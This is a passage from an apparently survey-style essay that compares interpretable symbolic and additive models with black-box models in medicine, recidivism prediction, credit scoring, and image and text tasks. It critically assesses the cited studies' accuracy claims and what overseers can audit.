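Many medical models predict how long it will be before something happens. The data are incomplete because some patients leave the study, or the study ends, before the event. For these patients, researchers know only that the event had not happened by a certain date. The standard readable method, Cox regression, can use such patients. It models the hazard, the risk at time t for someone who has not yet had the event, as

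h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …)

where h₀ is a baseline that all patients share, the x's are the patient's measurements and the θ's are weights.

In *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression*, Rovito and Virgolin (2025) replaced each x with a small formula evolved by genetic programming. Each formula had at most seven nodes, and the search favoured models that were accurate and used few different variables. They measured accuracy by the concordance index, the chance that a model correctly predicts which of two patients will have the event first. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows medians over 50 random splits of each dataset.

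| Dataset | Records | Random forest | Boosted trees | Symbolic, most variables | Symbolic, three variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBC2 (liver disease) | 1,945 | 0.800 | 0.784 | 0.770 | 0.758 |
| Support2 (seriously ill inpatients) | 9,105 | 0.662 | 0.652 | 0.649 | 0.652 |
| Framingham (heart study) | 11,627 | 0.750 | 0.754 | 0.756 | 0.736 |
| METABRIC (breast cancer) | 2,509 | 0.671 | 0.668 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
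| METABRIC (relapse) | 2,509 | 0.621 | 0.617 | 0.608 | 0.615 |

The largest symbolic models were significantly less accurate than both black-box methods on the liver and relapse datasets. On the other three, they were about as accurate as the black-box methods, though significantly better than the forest on Framingham. The three-variable models are more relevant to oversight. They came within 0.02 of the better black-box method on four datasets and were more accurate on three than the largest symbolic models, which had probably overfitted.

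Cox regression did nearly as well when it could use many variables, and on Support2 it scored 0.666, higher than any score in the table. These datasets may therefore contain little predictive information that a weighted sum misses, which would keep the gap small for any readable method. Symbolic regression had its clearest advantage over Cox regression when both used only three variables. On METABRIC, for example, it scored 0.668 and Cox regression scored 0.634. Rovito and Virgolin did not test any neural networks.

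A longer formula can still be more accurate. *Developing a novel Comorbidities Index for predicting 10-year mortality in Prostate Cancer* (2026) reports a concordance of 0.657 for an evolved formula with 101 nodes and 0.63 for one with 31. According to the paper, clinicians can interpret only the shorter one, because the longer one contains many S-shaped functions.

### Large wins in small studies

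Two studies report that symbolic regression beat black-box models by a wide margin. *DeepPySR* (Chen, Vinsen and colleagues, 2026) extends PySR for data with many overlapping variables. It replaces variables with constants more and more often as the search goes on, so that only useful variables remain. It can also search for a second layer of formulas that express the chosen variables in terms of others.

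On a heart disease dataset of 303 patients, DeepPySR had an F1 score of 0.898. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Ordinary PySR scored 0.787, and the best conventional model, an ensemble of trees, scored 0.805. A DeepPySR formula with 34 nodes still reached 0.879. DeepPySR also predicted body fat more accurately in a dataset of 252 people, with an R² of 0.794 compared with 0.693 for the best conventional model. On a diabetes survey of 253,680 people, its F1 was 0.350, below XGBoost's 0.401. These results match the pattern on general benchmarks, where symbolic regression does best on datasets with few rows.

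The sizes of the wins are less reliable. Chen and colleagues tried 27 settings for the search and nine for choosing a formula, and they report results from the same five-fold cross-validation they used to compare them. They had no separate test set because they thought a single split of such small datasets would be too noisy, but they could have chosen the settings within each training fold, as La Cava and colleagues did for the forest. The best of so many attempts on 303 patients will look better than it is, and they describe no similar search for the conventional models.

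F1 also depends on the threshold for a positive prediction. This matters most for the stroke dataset, where about 5% of people had had a stroke. DeepPySR had the highest F1 on this dataset, 0.257, but only 17% of the people it flagged had had a stroke. The paper gives the size of the dataset as 5,110 in some places and 43,400 in others.

*Using interpretable machine learning to predict bloodstream infection and antimicrobial resistance* (Ferrari, Arina and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,142 intensive-care patients in London, 132 of whom had a bloodstream infection. The most accurate formula used three variables and had an AUROC of 0.79. None of the ten other methods, including random forests and boosted trees, exceeded 0.61 with 24 variables.

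It would be surprising if all of those methods missed a relationship among three variables. The test set was a fifth of the data and had only about 26 infected patients, and Ferrari and colleagues chose the formula with the highest AUROC from a Pareto front. They also excluded patients with any missing value, which removed more than three-quarters of the original group. The results table also has an error. It gives logistic regression 88% accuracy and zero specificity, which is impossible because 88% of patients are uninfected and zero specificity means that the model wrongly flagged all of them. Some columns are probably mislabeled. The result needs to be replicated on other patients before anyone relies on it.

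### Use in patient care

Readable scores such as CART and MEWS are already common in hospitals, but people designed those two by hand. No clinical formula found by symbolic regression appears to have been tested in a published trial or reported in routine use.

La Cava and colleagues write that their formulas need refinement and further validation before clinical use. Aldeia and colleagues leave prospective tests of the GPT-4o method to future work, and Ferrari and colleagues leave open which of their formulas a hospital should choose. Van Maurik, Doodeman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* that a model must first be shown to be accurate in the population where it will be used, which they call targeted validation. *Introduction to using symbolic regression for interpretable machine learning in healthcare*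 adds regulatory requirements, approval by the health system, support from clinicians, checks for bias and continued monitoring.

Ferrari and colleagues point out that staff can paste a formula into a spreadsheet or any record system. Preparing the inputs is harder. To use FEAT's hypertension formula, a hospital would have to calculate variables such as a patient's yearly number of visits while on four or more drugs exactly as La Cava and colleagues did.

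The closest evidence from practice is a pilot that Aldeia and colleagues cite, in which computer prompts increased screening for primary aldosteronism from 2% of eligible patients to at least 16%. The prompts apparently relied on hand-written criteria. If most eligible patients still go untested after a prompt, how doctors and patients respond may limit the benefit more than whether the AUPRC is 0.78 or 0.90.

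## Accuracy in credit and criminal justice, and why noise narrows the gap

On several of the survival datasets, a weighted sum of a patient's measurements predicted about as well as a random forest. Researchers often find the same with data on borrowers and defendants. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand had shown by 2005 that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets.

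Rudin and several co-authors have since proposed that noise in the outcomes explains why simple models are nearly as accurate as complex ones. Whether someone repays a loan or commits another crime depends partly on events that no record contains, so a complex model can find little that a simple one misses.

### How noise makes room for simple models

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. (The film *Rashomon* tells the story of one crime through several conflicting accounts.) Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the corresponding set for a class of models, such as all decision trees of a certain depth. If L(f) is a model's error rate on the training data and f* is the best model in the class, the Rashomon set contains every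 model f with

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

where θ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. If the best tree is wrong on 30% of cases and θ is one percentage point, every tree with an error of at most 31% belongs to the set. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in the class that belong to it.

Rudin argued in 2018 that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr later proved this in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) under certain conditions, mainly that simple models can closely approximate complex ones. Rudin explains the idea with polynomials in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). Any wiggly curve has smoother curves close to it, so a Rashomon set that includes everything close to the wiggly curve also includes a smoother curve that is nearly as accurate.

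Semenova and colleagues argue in four steps that noise leads to large Rashomon sets:

1. Noise in the outcomes makes every model's errors more variable.
2. Error on the training data therefore becomes a worse guide to error on new data, and complex models overfit.
3. Analysts notice this when they validate their models, and switch to a simpler class. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four datasets, cross-validation selected shallower decision trees.
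4. A larger share of the models in a simpler class are good ones, because each extra level of branching adds many more bad trees than good ones. On 14 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the depth of the trees rose from one to seven.

A small calculation shows how noise lets simple models into the set. Suppose each yes-or-no outcome flips with probability ρ. A model whose error was e before the flips then has an error of

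e + ρ(1 − 2e)

The table applies this to four imaginary models, with ρ = 0.3.

| Model | Error without noise | Error with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 10% | 34.0% |
| Ten-rule list | 13% | 35.2% |
| Three-rule list | 14% | 35.6% |
| Single rule | 20% | 38.0% |

With θ set to two percentage points, only the forest is in the Rashomon set before the flips. Both rule lists join it afterwards, because the noise multiplies every difference in error between the models by 1 − 2ρ, which is 0.4. Noise also makes the differences harder to measure. On 1,000 test cases, chance typically moves the forest's measured error by 1.5 points, compared with 0.9 without noise, so its remaining lead of 1.6 points over the three-rule list could easily be luck.

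### Cases the argument does not cover

Noise doesn't close the gap if simple models can't express the pattern. In the parity tasks described earlier, the correct program makes no errors and a weighted sum of the inputs does no better than chance. If 30% of the labels flip, the program's error rises to 30% and the weighted sum's stays at 50%, so a gap of 20 points remains.

The argument also fails where there is little noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a complicated function that determines every label exactly. Rudin counts image recognition and language as low-noise problems, since the correct label for a photograph of a chair is always the same.

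The formula that Semenova and colleagues use for step 2 limits how far the true error can exceed the training error, and this limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases. A lender with millions of loans can therefore train a complex model with much less overfitting, so there is less pressure to simplify in step 3. Noise still shrinks the differences between models, however much data there is.

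The proof of step 4 covers only decision trees with yes-or-no inputs. It assumes, among other things, that every end point of a good tree classifies clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and noise makes this less likely. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. In one experiment, they flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, and the number of good trees rose on average. They judged the trees only by whether their answers were right or wrong, whereas a lender that sets interest rates by risk also needs accurate probabilities.

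Nor does the argument help an overseer choose among the models in a Rashomon set, which can give the same person different answers.

### Predicting who will reoffend

COMPAS, a commercial risk score used by US courts, is the usual test case. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it takes answers to 137 questions, such as whether a defendant's parents ever went to prison, and returns a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 5 to 7 count as medium risk and 8 to 10 as high risk. In 2016, ProPublica published an analysis of the scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The analysis is best known for its finding on race. *Algorithmic fairness* reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been classed as higher risk. Researchers have also used ProPublica's data to test other models on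 the same people.

In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), Angelino and colleagues did this with CORELS, a method that searches for the best list of if/then rules built from a fixed set of conditions. It subtracts a penalty for each rule and proves that no other list scores higher. One such list, which Rudin's 2018 paper prints, predicts a new arrest within two years for

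- men aged 18 to 20
- people in their early twenties with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A reader can see at once that it flags every 19-year-old man, including those with no record.

Over ten test samples, CORELS lists correctly predicted whether defendants would reoffend 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS did so 66.0% of the time when a medium or high score counted as a prediction of reoffending. Each figure varied by nearly two points from sample to sample, so the two methods were about equally accurate. They also performed similarly within each racial group, Black and white, so the short CORELS lists did not remove the racial difference in error rates.

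In 2018, Dressel and Farid published an even simpler model, a logistic regression that used only age and the number of previous convictions. It was right about 67% of the time, while a more flexible model with seven inputs was right 65% of the time. They also recruited 400 people online, each of whom read 50 short descriptions of defendants and guessed who would reoffend. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that these participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. All these figures are modest, since predicting that nobody will be rearrested is right about 55% of the time in this data.

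These comparisons favour the simple models because researchers fitted them to defendants from Broward County, while COMPAS was built elsewhere for wider use. Reducing COMPAS's ten-point score to yes or no also discards information. The results are strong evidence that COMPAS gives a court no extra accuracy, but weaker evidence that no black box could do better.

Later studies have compared black boxes with rivals trained on the same data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) tested additive models on ten datasets from fields that included criminal justice and finance. The best additive models had about the same average AUROC as boosted trees. When Kumar and colleagues ran 12 interpretable learners on their eight prediction tasks in 2026, CORELS came second to SLIPPER, the rule learner on which they based CLIPPER.

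### The home-equity data

In 2001, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac told Breiman about a scorecard, a type of additive model, that slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. All his scorecards with 27 to 36 inputs did equally well, an example of the Rashomon effect. Breiman thought the case was an exception. Nobody outside the company could check it because the data were private.

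Fair Isaac, now called FICO, later released the records of 10,459 people with home-equity credit lines for a 2018 competition. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted whether each person would repay within two years, and then to explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and argued that the black box was unnecessary.

In *GAM(E) CHANGER OR NOT?*, Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022) tested that claim on the home-equity data and 11 other datasets. They compared five additive models and their relatives with logistic regression, decision trees and four black-box models. The table shows F1 scores for six of the seven yes-or-no tasks. EBMs are the boosted additive models described earlier.

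| Task | Logistic regression | EBM | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is water safe to drink? | 0.464 | 0.631 | 0.646 |
| Will a home-equity client repay? | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.722 |
| Will a customer leave a telephone company? | 0.799 | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Does a person earn over $50,000? | 0.846 | 0.866 | 0.868 |
| Will a bank's client open a deposit? | 0.888 | 0.895 | 0.899 |
| Is an airline passenger satisfied? | 0.875 | 0.945 | 0.963 |

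On the home-equity data, the best model was another additive model, GAMI-Net, with 0.728. Scores usually vary by about 0.01 between test samples, which is more than GAMI-Net's lead, so the fair conclusion is only that the black boxes had no advantage. Even logistic regression was within 0.004 of the best black box.

The other rows mostly fit the noise argument. Airline satisfaction is the most predictable outcome, and there the black box is clearly ahead of the EBM and far ahead of logistic regression. The best black box also did better at predicting hourly bicycle rentals, a numerical task, with an error about a third lower than the EBM's. That is a large difference, although Zschech and colleagues call the differences between the best readable and black-box models marginal. Water safety fits the argument less well. It is the hardest outcome to predict, yet logistic regression did very badly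 while more flexible additive models nearly matched the black box, so noise narrows the gap only for models that can represent the pattern.

Zschech and colleagues mostly used default settings, which may have lowered some methods' performance. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with extensive tuning. It tested seven additive models against seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, including COMPAS and the home-equity data, in 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

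"No strict trade-off" means that readable models can be as accurate as black boxes, though they may not always be. Mathias Kraus, who worked on both studies, also helped to create IGANN, one of the leading additive models. Billa and colleagues still consider the later study strong evidence, but point out that it leaves out other kinds of readable model. Both studies support replacing black boxes in credit with sets of curves, but whether a short formula would do as well is a separate question.

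### Evolved formulas in credit and fraud

*Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies genetic programming to two small, widely used credit datasets. Each candidate model feeds the outputs of ten evolved formulas into a logistic regression, much as in FEAT. The paper introduces a way to protect useful formulas from crossover and mutation. After each change, the software may restore the original formula, and is more likely to do so when that formula has a larger weight in the regression.

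The average AUROC on new applicants was 0.942 for the Australian data and 0.787 for the German data. These figures are little help in measuring the accuracy gap, because Zhang and colleagues did not test a black box. They also don't come from a readable model, because the software reduces the effect of noise by averaging the predictions of the 100 best candidates, which together contain 1,000 formulas. An overseer would want to know how well a single candidate predicts.

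The experiment provides some evidence for the noise argument. On the German data, protecting good formulas raised the AUROC in training from 0.832 to 0.844, but on new applicants it stayed at 0.787. On 98 general regression datasets, by contrast, the same change significantly improved accuracy on new data for 56 and reduced it for only three. Perhaps noisy credit records contain little more for a better search to find, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that their mathematical operators may not suit credit.

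Fraud is even less well studied. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which engineered features, such as summaries of a customer's past transactions, improved fraud detection, but they report no fraud results of their own. The noise argument may also be weaker for fraud, because a payment is already fraudulent or honest when the bank judges it, whereas a default depends on what happens after the loan.

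### What one percentage point costs a lender

A lender might still object that a gap too small to notice in a benchmark is expensive over millions of loans. Suppose that 100,000 of a million loan applicants would default. The lender earns $600 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default. It refuses the 200,000 applicants its model ranks as riskiest. These refusals exclude 50% of future defaulters with the better model and 49% with the weaker one.

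| | Better model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Future defaulters approved | 50,000 | 51,000 |
| Good borrowers approved | 750,000 | 749,000 |
| Profit | $200.0 million | $194.4 million |

The weaker model costs the lender $5.6 million, or 2.8% of its profit, and leads it to refuse another 1,000 applicants who would have repaid.

The objection is sound, and it can't be settled with the public benchmarks. In a test on 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of whom default, chance typically moves the share of defaulters caught by 1.6 percentage points, more than the gap between the models. With a million applicants, it moves the share by only 0.16 points. A large lender can therefore measure the gap on its own loans, although it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can then compare the loss with what it would spend on checking a black box. The gap may also favour the readable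 model, as it slightly did on the home-equity data.

### Randomness or missing information

Another objection is that models may tie because they all lack the same information, rather than because the outcome is random. The noise argument does not distinguish between these causes, since Rudin calls a problem noisy if people with the same inputs can have different outcomes, whatever the reason. Semenova and colleagues give the example of whether a person released from prison will find a job. This is unpredictable from a criminal record, but less so for someone who knows about a job offer.

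A tie therefore shows only that the models have extracted all the predictive information in their inputs. Better inputs could reduce the noise and reopen the gap, especially raw data, such as every transaction on an account, from which a neural network can build its own features. In the home-equity data, experts had already done much of this work by condensing each credit history into 23 columns.

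For COMPAS, more of the same kind of information doesn't seem to help, since 137 questions predicted no better than two facts. An auditor can estimate the highest accuracy a given set of inputs allows by grouping people whose inputs are identical. If 100 defendants have the same age, sex and record, and 35 of them are rearrested, no model that uses only those inputs can be right about more than 65 of them. Where a simple model already reaches this limit, only new inputs can improve accuracy.

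The records may also be wrong. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are noisy, and an arrest is not the same as a crime. Such errors can make two models look closer in accuracy than they are. If the flips in the earlier example were recording errors, the forest's true lead over the three-rule list would still be four points, but the measured lead would be only 1.6. An auditor who knows the error rate ρ can recover the true gap by dividing the measured one by 1 − 2ρ, but only if mistakes are equally likely for everyone. With arrests they probably aren't, because police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

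## Accuracy on images, text and sensor signals

Most of the datasets discussed so far had ready-made columns, such as average blood pressure or the number of prior arrests. Photographs, documents and sensor recordings don't, so a symbolic model first needs useful features, and its accuracy depends mostly on where those features come from.

### Why single pixels and squares are poor inputs

A handwritten 5 is still a 5 if it moves one pixel to the right, but many of its pixels switch between black and white, so a formula that relies on a few particular pixels will often fail. There are also far too many formulas to search. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. A formula with seven nodes can use at most four of them, but there are still about 120 trillion such formulas, counted the same way as the 12 billion for 77 hospital variables.

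*Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) uses chess to explain the problem. A decision tree whose inputs are the 64 squares of the board may miss a queen if it stops before testing every square. But if someone supplies the material balance (the total value of White's pieces minus Black's), even a very shallow tree predicts the winner much better than chance.

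Sensor signals have the same problem, since it is hard to tell how a person is moving from a single motion-sensor reading. The formulas evolved in *A New Evolutionary Algorithm-Based Home Monitoring Device for Parkinson’s Dyskinesia* therefore take in a whole window of readings to grade the patient's involuntary movements. FEAT instead used ready-made summaries of the intensive-care records.

### Features written by a language model

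Neural networks learn their own features from raw data. Poesia and Sampaio instead had a language model write features as short Python functions, each of which turns a chess position, an image or a text into one number. Decision trees then combine the numbers. The researchers call the result a Learned Programmatic Representation (LeaPR) and tested two ways of building one.

The first method, F2, trains a random forest on all the features written so far and measures how much each one contributes to the forest's predictions. It shows the language model the best features and a random sample of the others, with their scores, and asks for ten more. F2 rescores every feature in each round. If it scored each feature only by how much it improved the forest when it was added, the earliest features would always look best because they had the least competition.

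The second method, D-ID3, grows a single decision tree. The software finds the end point that accounts for the most error and gives the language model the chain of tests that leads there. For chess and text, it adds some of the examples that reach that point, with their correct answers. The language model proposes features that might separate the examples at that point, and the software makes the split that works best. The features become more specialised as the tree grows. Late in one chess run, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 51 lines of code to score pawns by how close they were to promotion.

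Each run produced up to 1,000 features, and Poesia and Sampaio then trained a new forest of 500 trees on them. A D-ID3 run with GPT-5 mini cost no more than $5. The table shows the best LeaPR result on each measure.

| Task and measure | Best LeaPR | Forest on raw input | Best neural network tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: error in the chance of winning (lower is better) | 0.156 | 0.248 | 0.161 |
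| Chess: finds the best move | 33.5% | 14.5% | 30.3% |
| Handwritten digits: accuracy | 96.9% | 95.6% | 98.8% |
| Items of clothing: accuracy | 88.5% | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| Human or AI text: F1 | 98.8 | – | 99.0 |

The chess result is impressive because LeaPR learned from 200,000 positions, compared with the network's 50 million. Stockfish, the strongest public chess program, supplied the correct answers. But the network could still improve with more data. In earlier work by another team, the same network design found the best move 58.5% of the time after training on 500 million positions, while LeaPR's forests barely improved when trained on more than 200,000.

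Different versions also did best on the two chess measures. The version with features from GPT-4o mini, an older model, had the lowest error in predicting the chance of winning but found the best move only 17% of the time. Choosing a move requires comparing nearly identical positions, which a model can rank wrongly even if it is accurate across varied positions.

LeaPR did worse than neural networks on images. On the digits, its best version made about two and a half times as many errors as the best network. On both image tasks, three of its four versions were also less accurate than a forest that used raw pixels, though pixels are more useful in these small, centred images than in ordinary photographs. The language model was at a disadvantage because it received only labels such as "digit 5" and never the images. It still proposed some good features, such as counting the loose ends of pen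 strokes to tell a 5 from an 8.

On text, LeaPR nearly matched Ghostbuster, a specialised detector of AI writing. Two of LeaPR's three most important features were the share of quotation marks that are curly and the share of text inside parentheses. Human writers in this collection mostly used either all curly or all straight quotation marks, while AI texts mixed them. That difference probably reflects software settings, and anyone could defeat the feature with find-and-replace. A reviewer can easily see this weakness by reading the features, but not from a high score on texts from the same collection.

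### Readable features in an unreadable forest

An auditor can read any one of these features but not the whole model, because a chess model can contain 50,000 lines of code and 500 trees of up to 50 levels each. To find out which features mattered, Poesia and Sampaio had to use SHAP, one of the post-hoc methods that Rudin criticises. In Lipton's terms, the forest's inputs are meaningful, but nobody could simulate its computation.

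The language model's descriptions of its features can also be wrong. According to its description, one chess feature measures the pressure on each king as a "weighted sum of attackers near each king", but its code counts only pieces that attack the king's own square, so the feature is zero unless a king is in check. An auditor who reads only the descriptions would miss this.

Readable features still help trace errors. Poesia and Sampaio trained a LeaPR model to distinguish land birds from water birds in photographs. It correctly classified every land bird on a land background, but only 84% of those on water. For one misclassified bird, the three most influential features measured colour in the centre of the picture, and two of their descriptions mentioned vegetation. Testing each background separately exposed the fault, and the features then showed its cause. A developer could delete the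 vegetation features and retrain, although Poesia and Sampaio did not try this.

### Image pipelines evolved from standard filters

Genetic programming can also build features from image operations that people designed long ago, such as blurring, sharpening and filling holes. *Evolutionary design of explainable algorithms for biomedical image segmentation* (Cortacero, McKenzie and colleagues, 2023) introduced Kartezio, which assembles pipelines from 42 such operations to segment images, meaning to outline each cell or tumour. Each step can use the output of any earlier step, and a fixed final step can separate cells that touch.

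One study compared Kartezio with three neural networks on a set of 89 training and 11 test images of cultured nerve cells. The measure, AP50, counts a cell as found if the predicted outline and the human one share at least half of their combined area. Kartezio's best pipeline scored 0.89, close to the 0.91 of Cellpose, the best network. But 0.89 was the highest test score among many pipelines, and the average run with all 89 training images scored about 0.86. The more useful finding is that, on average, Kartezio matched one of the two weaker networks after training on only three images and the other after six.

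Kartezio also beat Cellpose at outlining cell nuclei in melanoma tissue, but that comparison was uneven. Cortacero and colleagues had trained Kartezio on 12 images from the same collection and used a general version of Cellpose that had not been trained on them.

They then explained one tumour-outlining pipeline step by step. It subtracts one colour channel from another to remove immune cells, blurs the result, detects edges and picks out small dark objects. It keeps only what falls inside a mask of bright areas, fills the holes and smooths the border. A pathologist could follow this and suggest a change. The best single pipeline had an overlap score of 0.89 with the pathologist's outlines. Averaging 100 pipelines raised the score only to 0.90, and a reviewer would have to read all 100 instead of one.

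Evolved programs trail the stronger neural networks by about 17 percentage points at recognising cancer in PatchCamelyon, a public set of small tissue images. In *Evolved and Transparent Pipelines for Biomedical Image Classification* (2025), the best of 100 evolved programs correctly classified 76% of the test images. The best network that the researchers trained reached 77.1%, but it was weak. *THUNDER* (2025), a benchmark of networks pretrained on tissue images, reports about 93% for several of them on the same task.

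Evolved pipelines may also be losing their advantage on tasks with few labels. *PRISM* (2026) found that pretrained pathology networks reached an F1 of at least 0.80 on PatchCamelyon with 1% of the labels. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of evolved pipelines and current networks on segmentation.

Small pipelines are more promising where the images vary little. Williams and Seltzman (2026), in *Optimization of Precipitate Segmentation Through Linear Genetic Programming of Image Processing*, evolved a pipeline that prepares microscope images of copper alloys so that other software can outline tiny particles. It has five steps: stretch the contrast, even it out locally, brighten dark areas, sharpen, and remove specks. The resulting outlines differed from a human's on 1.8% of pixels. The process took about two seconds, while annotation by hand can take an hour.

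That error is hard to judge, because it depends on how much of each image the particles cover. If they covered 5%, a blank result would be wrong on only 5% of pixels. Williams and Seltzman had 21 images in all and did not test a neural network.

Factories often control the camera, the lighting and the product, which should also help. In *Have I Solved This Before?*, Margraf, Cui and Hähner (2026) use earlier comparisons with deep networks to argue that simple measures of an image's complexity can indicate in advance where a small pipeline will be enough.

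### Questions that a language model answers

For text, a feature can also be a question in plain English. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, write ten yes-or-no questions for each task. The same model answered them for every example, and a logistic regression made a prediction from the ten answers. After each round, the language model received the regression's errors and the effect of removing each question, and replaced the questions that didn't help.

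| Task | Regression on word counts | Ten evolved questions | Language model classifies directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (four classes) | 80.0% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotion in online comments (seven classes) | 31.3% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Home-equity default | 62.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

The evolved questions were clearly worse on news. Their small lead on emotions could be luck, because each test split had only about 100 examples. Butler and colleagues did not compare the evolved questions with a neural network trained for these tasks.

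The credit result looks the most relevant to oversight. When asked directly, the language model labelled 81% of applicants as risky, although only half were. But the questions for this task were simple thresholds, such as whether an applicant has fewer than 15 satisfactory accounts. Ordinary code can check these exactly, without a language model. The study also did not include logistic regression on the original columns, which nearly matched the best black box in the earlier comparison by Zschech and colleagues.

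For text, the language model still has to answer the questions for each new case. One emotion question, for example, is about negated praise that indicates sarcasm. If the model answers incorrectly, the regression applies the correct weight to a false input, and nothing in the regression reveals the mistake. Butler and colleagues recommend checking the answers separately from the final accuracy. CLIPPER's text rules and LeaPR's features avoid this risk because they run as ordinary code.

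### Forecasting chaotic series

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow until forecasts become useless. *Turning Time Series into Algebraic Equations* (Panja, Younes and Chakraborty, 2026) tested symbolic forecasting on simulated data from 132 chaotic systems, with 1,000 training points each. A method built on PySR was the most accurate overall, ahead of boosted trees and several neural networks.

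Small training sets and data from known equations favour formulas, as they did on the tabular benchmarks. The methods also had to predict just one step ahead, with about 100 steps in each cycle, so the next value is usually close to the one before. The experiment doesn't show whether formulas can forecast further ahead, where chaos makes the task hard.

Panja and colleagues also forecast weekly dengue cases in San Juan and sea temperatures in the part of the Pacific used to track El Niño. The most accurate method on both was a version of a neural network built from sines, cosines, products and sometimes division, so that it can be written out as a formula. Its typical error was 20.7 cases for dengue, compared with 21.4 for the best conventional method, and 0.26°C for sea temperature, compared with 0.28°C. Each test covered a single year, and a different variant of the network won each time,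 so these leads may not hold in other tests.

The PySR-based method was less accurate on dengue, with an error of 23.3, but close on temperature, with 0.27. Its temperature formula is short enough to analyse:

next week = 0.985 × this week + 0.417

The formula's two sides are equal at 27.8°C, and each week it moves the temperature 1.5% of the way back to that value. For example, 29°C becomes 28.98°C, which is nearly the same as predicting no change. Run forward for months, the formula would predict a slow return to 27.8°C and never a new El Niño, even though its error one week ahead is among the lowest.

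The printed dengue formula always gives a number within 8.7% of the count four weeks earlier, but the paper's own analysis finds that the most recent week matters most. Perhaps the software numbered the weeks in reverse order. A hospital would need to resolve this discrepancy before using the formula.

### A network for the image and a formula for the decision

Another approach uses a neural network only to recognise something in the image, and a formula to make the decision. Malafaia, Schlender and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multimodal Explainable AI Models from Medical Images and Tabular Data*, built such a hybrid from 1,000 photographs of skin lesions and the patients' age, sex and lesion site. In the original data, the patients' details added little to the photographs, so the researchers made up a risk score for the hybrid to predict, with two points for melanoma and one more for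 age over 60. Because the score is invented, the experiment tests the method and not medical prediction.

They first trained a fully neural model on this score. The part that handles the photograph reduces it to one number, I, which is close to 1 for melanoma and close to 0 otherwise. Genetic programming then replaced the rest of the model with formulas, a small case of the distillation that the next section covers for controllers. The result is equivalent to

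risk = 2 × I + 1 for patients aged 63 or over

risk = 2 × I for everyone else

The correct score for a 70-year-old with melanoma is 3. The formula returns 3 if the network outputs I = 1. If the network misses the melanoma and outputs I = 0, the formula returns 1, the correct score for a 70-year-old with a harmless lesion.

An auditor can prove several properties of the formula without patient data. A missed melanoma lowers the score by two points, whatever the patient's age. Patients aged 61 or 62 get one point too few, because the formula's cut-off is 63 and the true one is 60. Malafaia and colleagues suggest that their training data may have had no patients of those ages, in which case a test on similar data would not reveal the fault.

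But the auditor can't prove that I is right for any particular photograph. Malafaia and colleagues provide a heat map of the regions that influenced it, but as Rudin's husky example showed, such a map can look sensible even when the label is wrong. Nobody specified that I should mean melanoma, either. The network learned I from the final score, and the name is an interpretation of what I correlates with.

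The whole hybrid had a balanced accuracy of 0.837, compared with 0.838 for the fully neural model, so using formulas barely reduced accuracy. When Malafaia and colleagues supplied the true diagnosis and age group, a model for the final step made no errors. Nearly all of the hybrid's mistakes therefore come from predicting the diagnosis and age group, while the auditor can check only the final step.

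Such hybrids would be more useful if the network reported findings that a doctor can see, such as an irregular border. The doctor could compare each finding with the photograph and correct it, and the formula would then give the right score for the corrected findings. Melanoma is a poor choice of finding for the network to report because confirming it takes a biopsy. Where nobody can check the findings case by case, an overseer has to treat the network like a laboratory instrument and measure its error rate separately for each group of patients.

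### Tasks without a competitive symbolic model

No symbolic model today is as accurate as pretrained networks at recognising objects in ordinary photographs or video, transcribing speech, or classifying tissue images. Poesia and Sampaio identify one likely reason. Each of their features works directly from the raw input, whereas a deep network builds features out of other features over many layers. They consider this layering important for harder tasks.

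Open-ended language tasks, such as summarising a patient's history, answering a customer's question or translating a contract, are even harder for symbolic models. These tasks have no fixed list of answers, and all the text models described here choose among a few labels. No readable formula or short program can write a usable summary. An overseer who needs a symbolic model has to narrow the task, for example by replacing a free-text summary with a fixed set of questions. Otherwise, the task requires a neural network, and the overseer must rely on testing it and on people checking its output.

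## Replacing neural controllers, by search or by distillation

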